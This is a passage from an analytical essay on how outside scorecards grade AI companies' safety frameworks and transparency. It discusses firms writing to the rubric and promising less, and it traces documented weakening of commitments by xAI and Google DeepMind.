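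Testing whether grades track conduct would require a measure of conduct that outsiders can count at every company, such as the share of new models released with the promised safety report. Incidents would have to be measured as a rate per task, under reporting rules that apply to every company, including careless ones. Even then, there are very few companies to compare. With nine, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate link between grades and conduct could go undetected for years.

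### Writing for the rubric, or promising less

Some companies change what they publish to improve their grades, and this can raise scores substantially. The first edition of Stanford's transparency index, in October 2023, used only information that companies had already made public, and the average score was 37. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and this information earned three of them about half of their points.

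In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators, and the average fell back to about 41. Wan and colleagues treat this as a real decline in openness, and part of it clearly was. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024. But some of the earlier gain may have been specific to the old questions. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the index, lists which companies wrote their own reports and which reports its team had to compile. The top three scorers all wrote their own, while the team compiled the reports for the bottom three.

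Writing for the rubric does little harm in a transparency index, because the index measures disclosure. A company that publishes its energy use to gain a point still becomes more transparent. A safety framework, however, can earn points for promises the company has not yet kept. A company that adds "we will commission an annual external audit" gains points on the day it publishes, but nobody is safer until the audits begin. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

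Grading can also create the opposite incentive, to promise less. If a grader checks only whether companies kept their word, a short, vague framework is the safest for a company. Stelling and colleagues report an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. This could happen if a score of 40% on a test would halt a project worth billions, because the people running the test would have a strong reason to find a lower score. A company that keeps some discretion might get more honest results, but it might also use that discretion to continue despite a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which.

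A third response may be to aim for the middle. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle for transparency. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If the same is true of safety frameworks, grades will raise the worst documents towards the average but do little to improve the best.

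These incentives are another reason to publish separate scores for the document and for compliance. A company can do well on both only by making demanding promises and keeping them. The compliance score is harder to produce because outsiders can see so little of what companies do.

### The case for grading documents anyway

Supporters of document scores can argue that outsiders have to work with what they can check. That's true, and the alternative is often to take the company's word for it. Alaga and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", and that regulators may soon have to judge frameworks, so they and other outsiders should start practising now. These are good reasons to grade documents, but they don't show that the grades measure safety.

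One of AI Lab Watch's designers, who posts as habryka, made a more modest version of the argument in the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. habryka wrote that the numbers help people find the interesting content, which is usually where companies differ most or score unusually high or low. Using scores as a kind of index to the evidence is sensible, but it works only for readers who click through, and headlines report the scores.

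Written commitments let outsiders see when a company weakens its policy, which it could otherwise do without anyone outside knowing. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but in the August version it wrote only "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a provision to the third version of its framework that lets it justify releasing a model on the ground that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found all of these changes by comparing texts, without any inside access.

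Stelling and colleagues admit that a company whose public commitments look weaker may not have become less careful in practice. It could strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, and some changes may correct a badly designed promise. They therefore want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons. They credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

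The last reply is that a weak document is a failure in itself, whatever the company does in private. Stelling and colleagues conclude that a framework with a low score, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This makes low scores more informative than high ones, which may reflect only good drafting. A company with a low score either manages its risks badly or manages them well without giving outsiders any way to know. Neither is acceptable from a company that may be building something very dangerous.

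Companies can defend vague frameworks by saying they are meant for internal use. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes a framework can serve. It can help a company learn how to manage risks that nobody fully understands yet, in which case vague and changeable language may be appropriate, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account, in which case such language is a serious defect. They find that current frameworks look more like the first, but don't say which purpose is right. The Seoul text largely settles the question for signatories, because two of its three outcomes are accountability and transparency. A company that signed it can't easily claim that its framework was meant only for its own staff.
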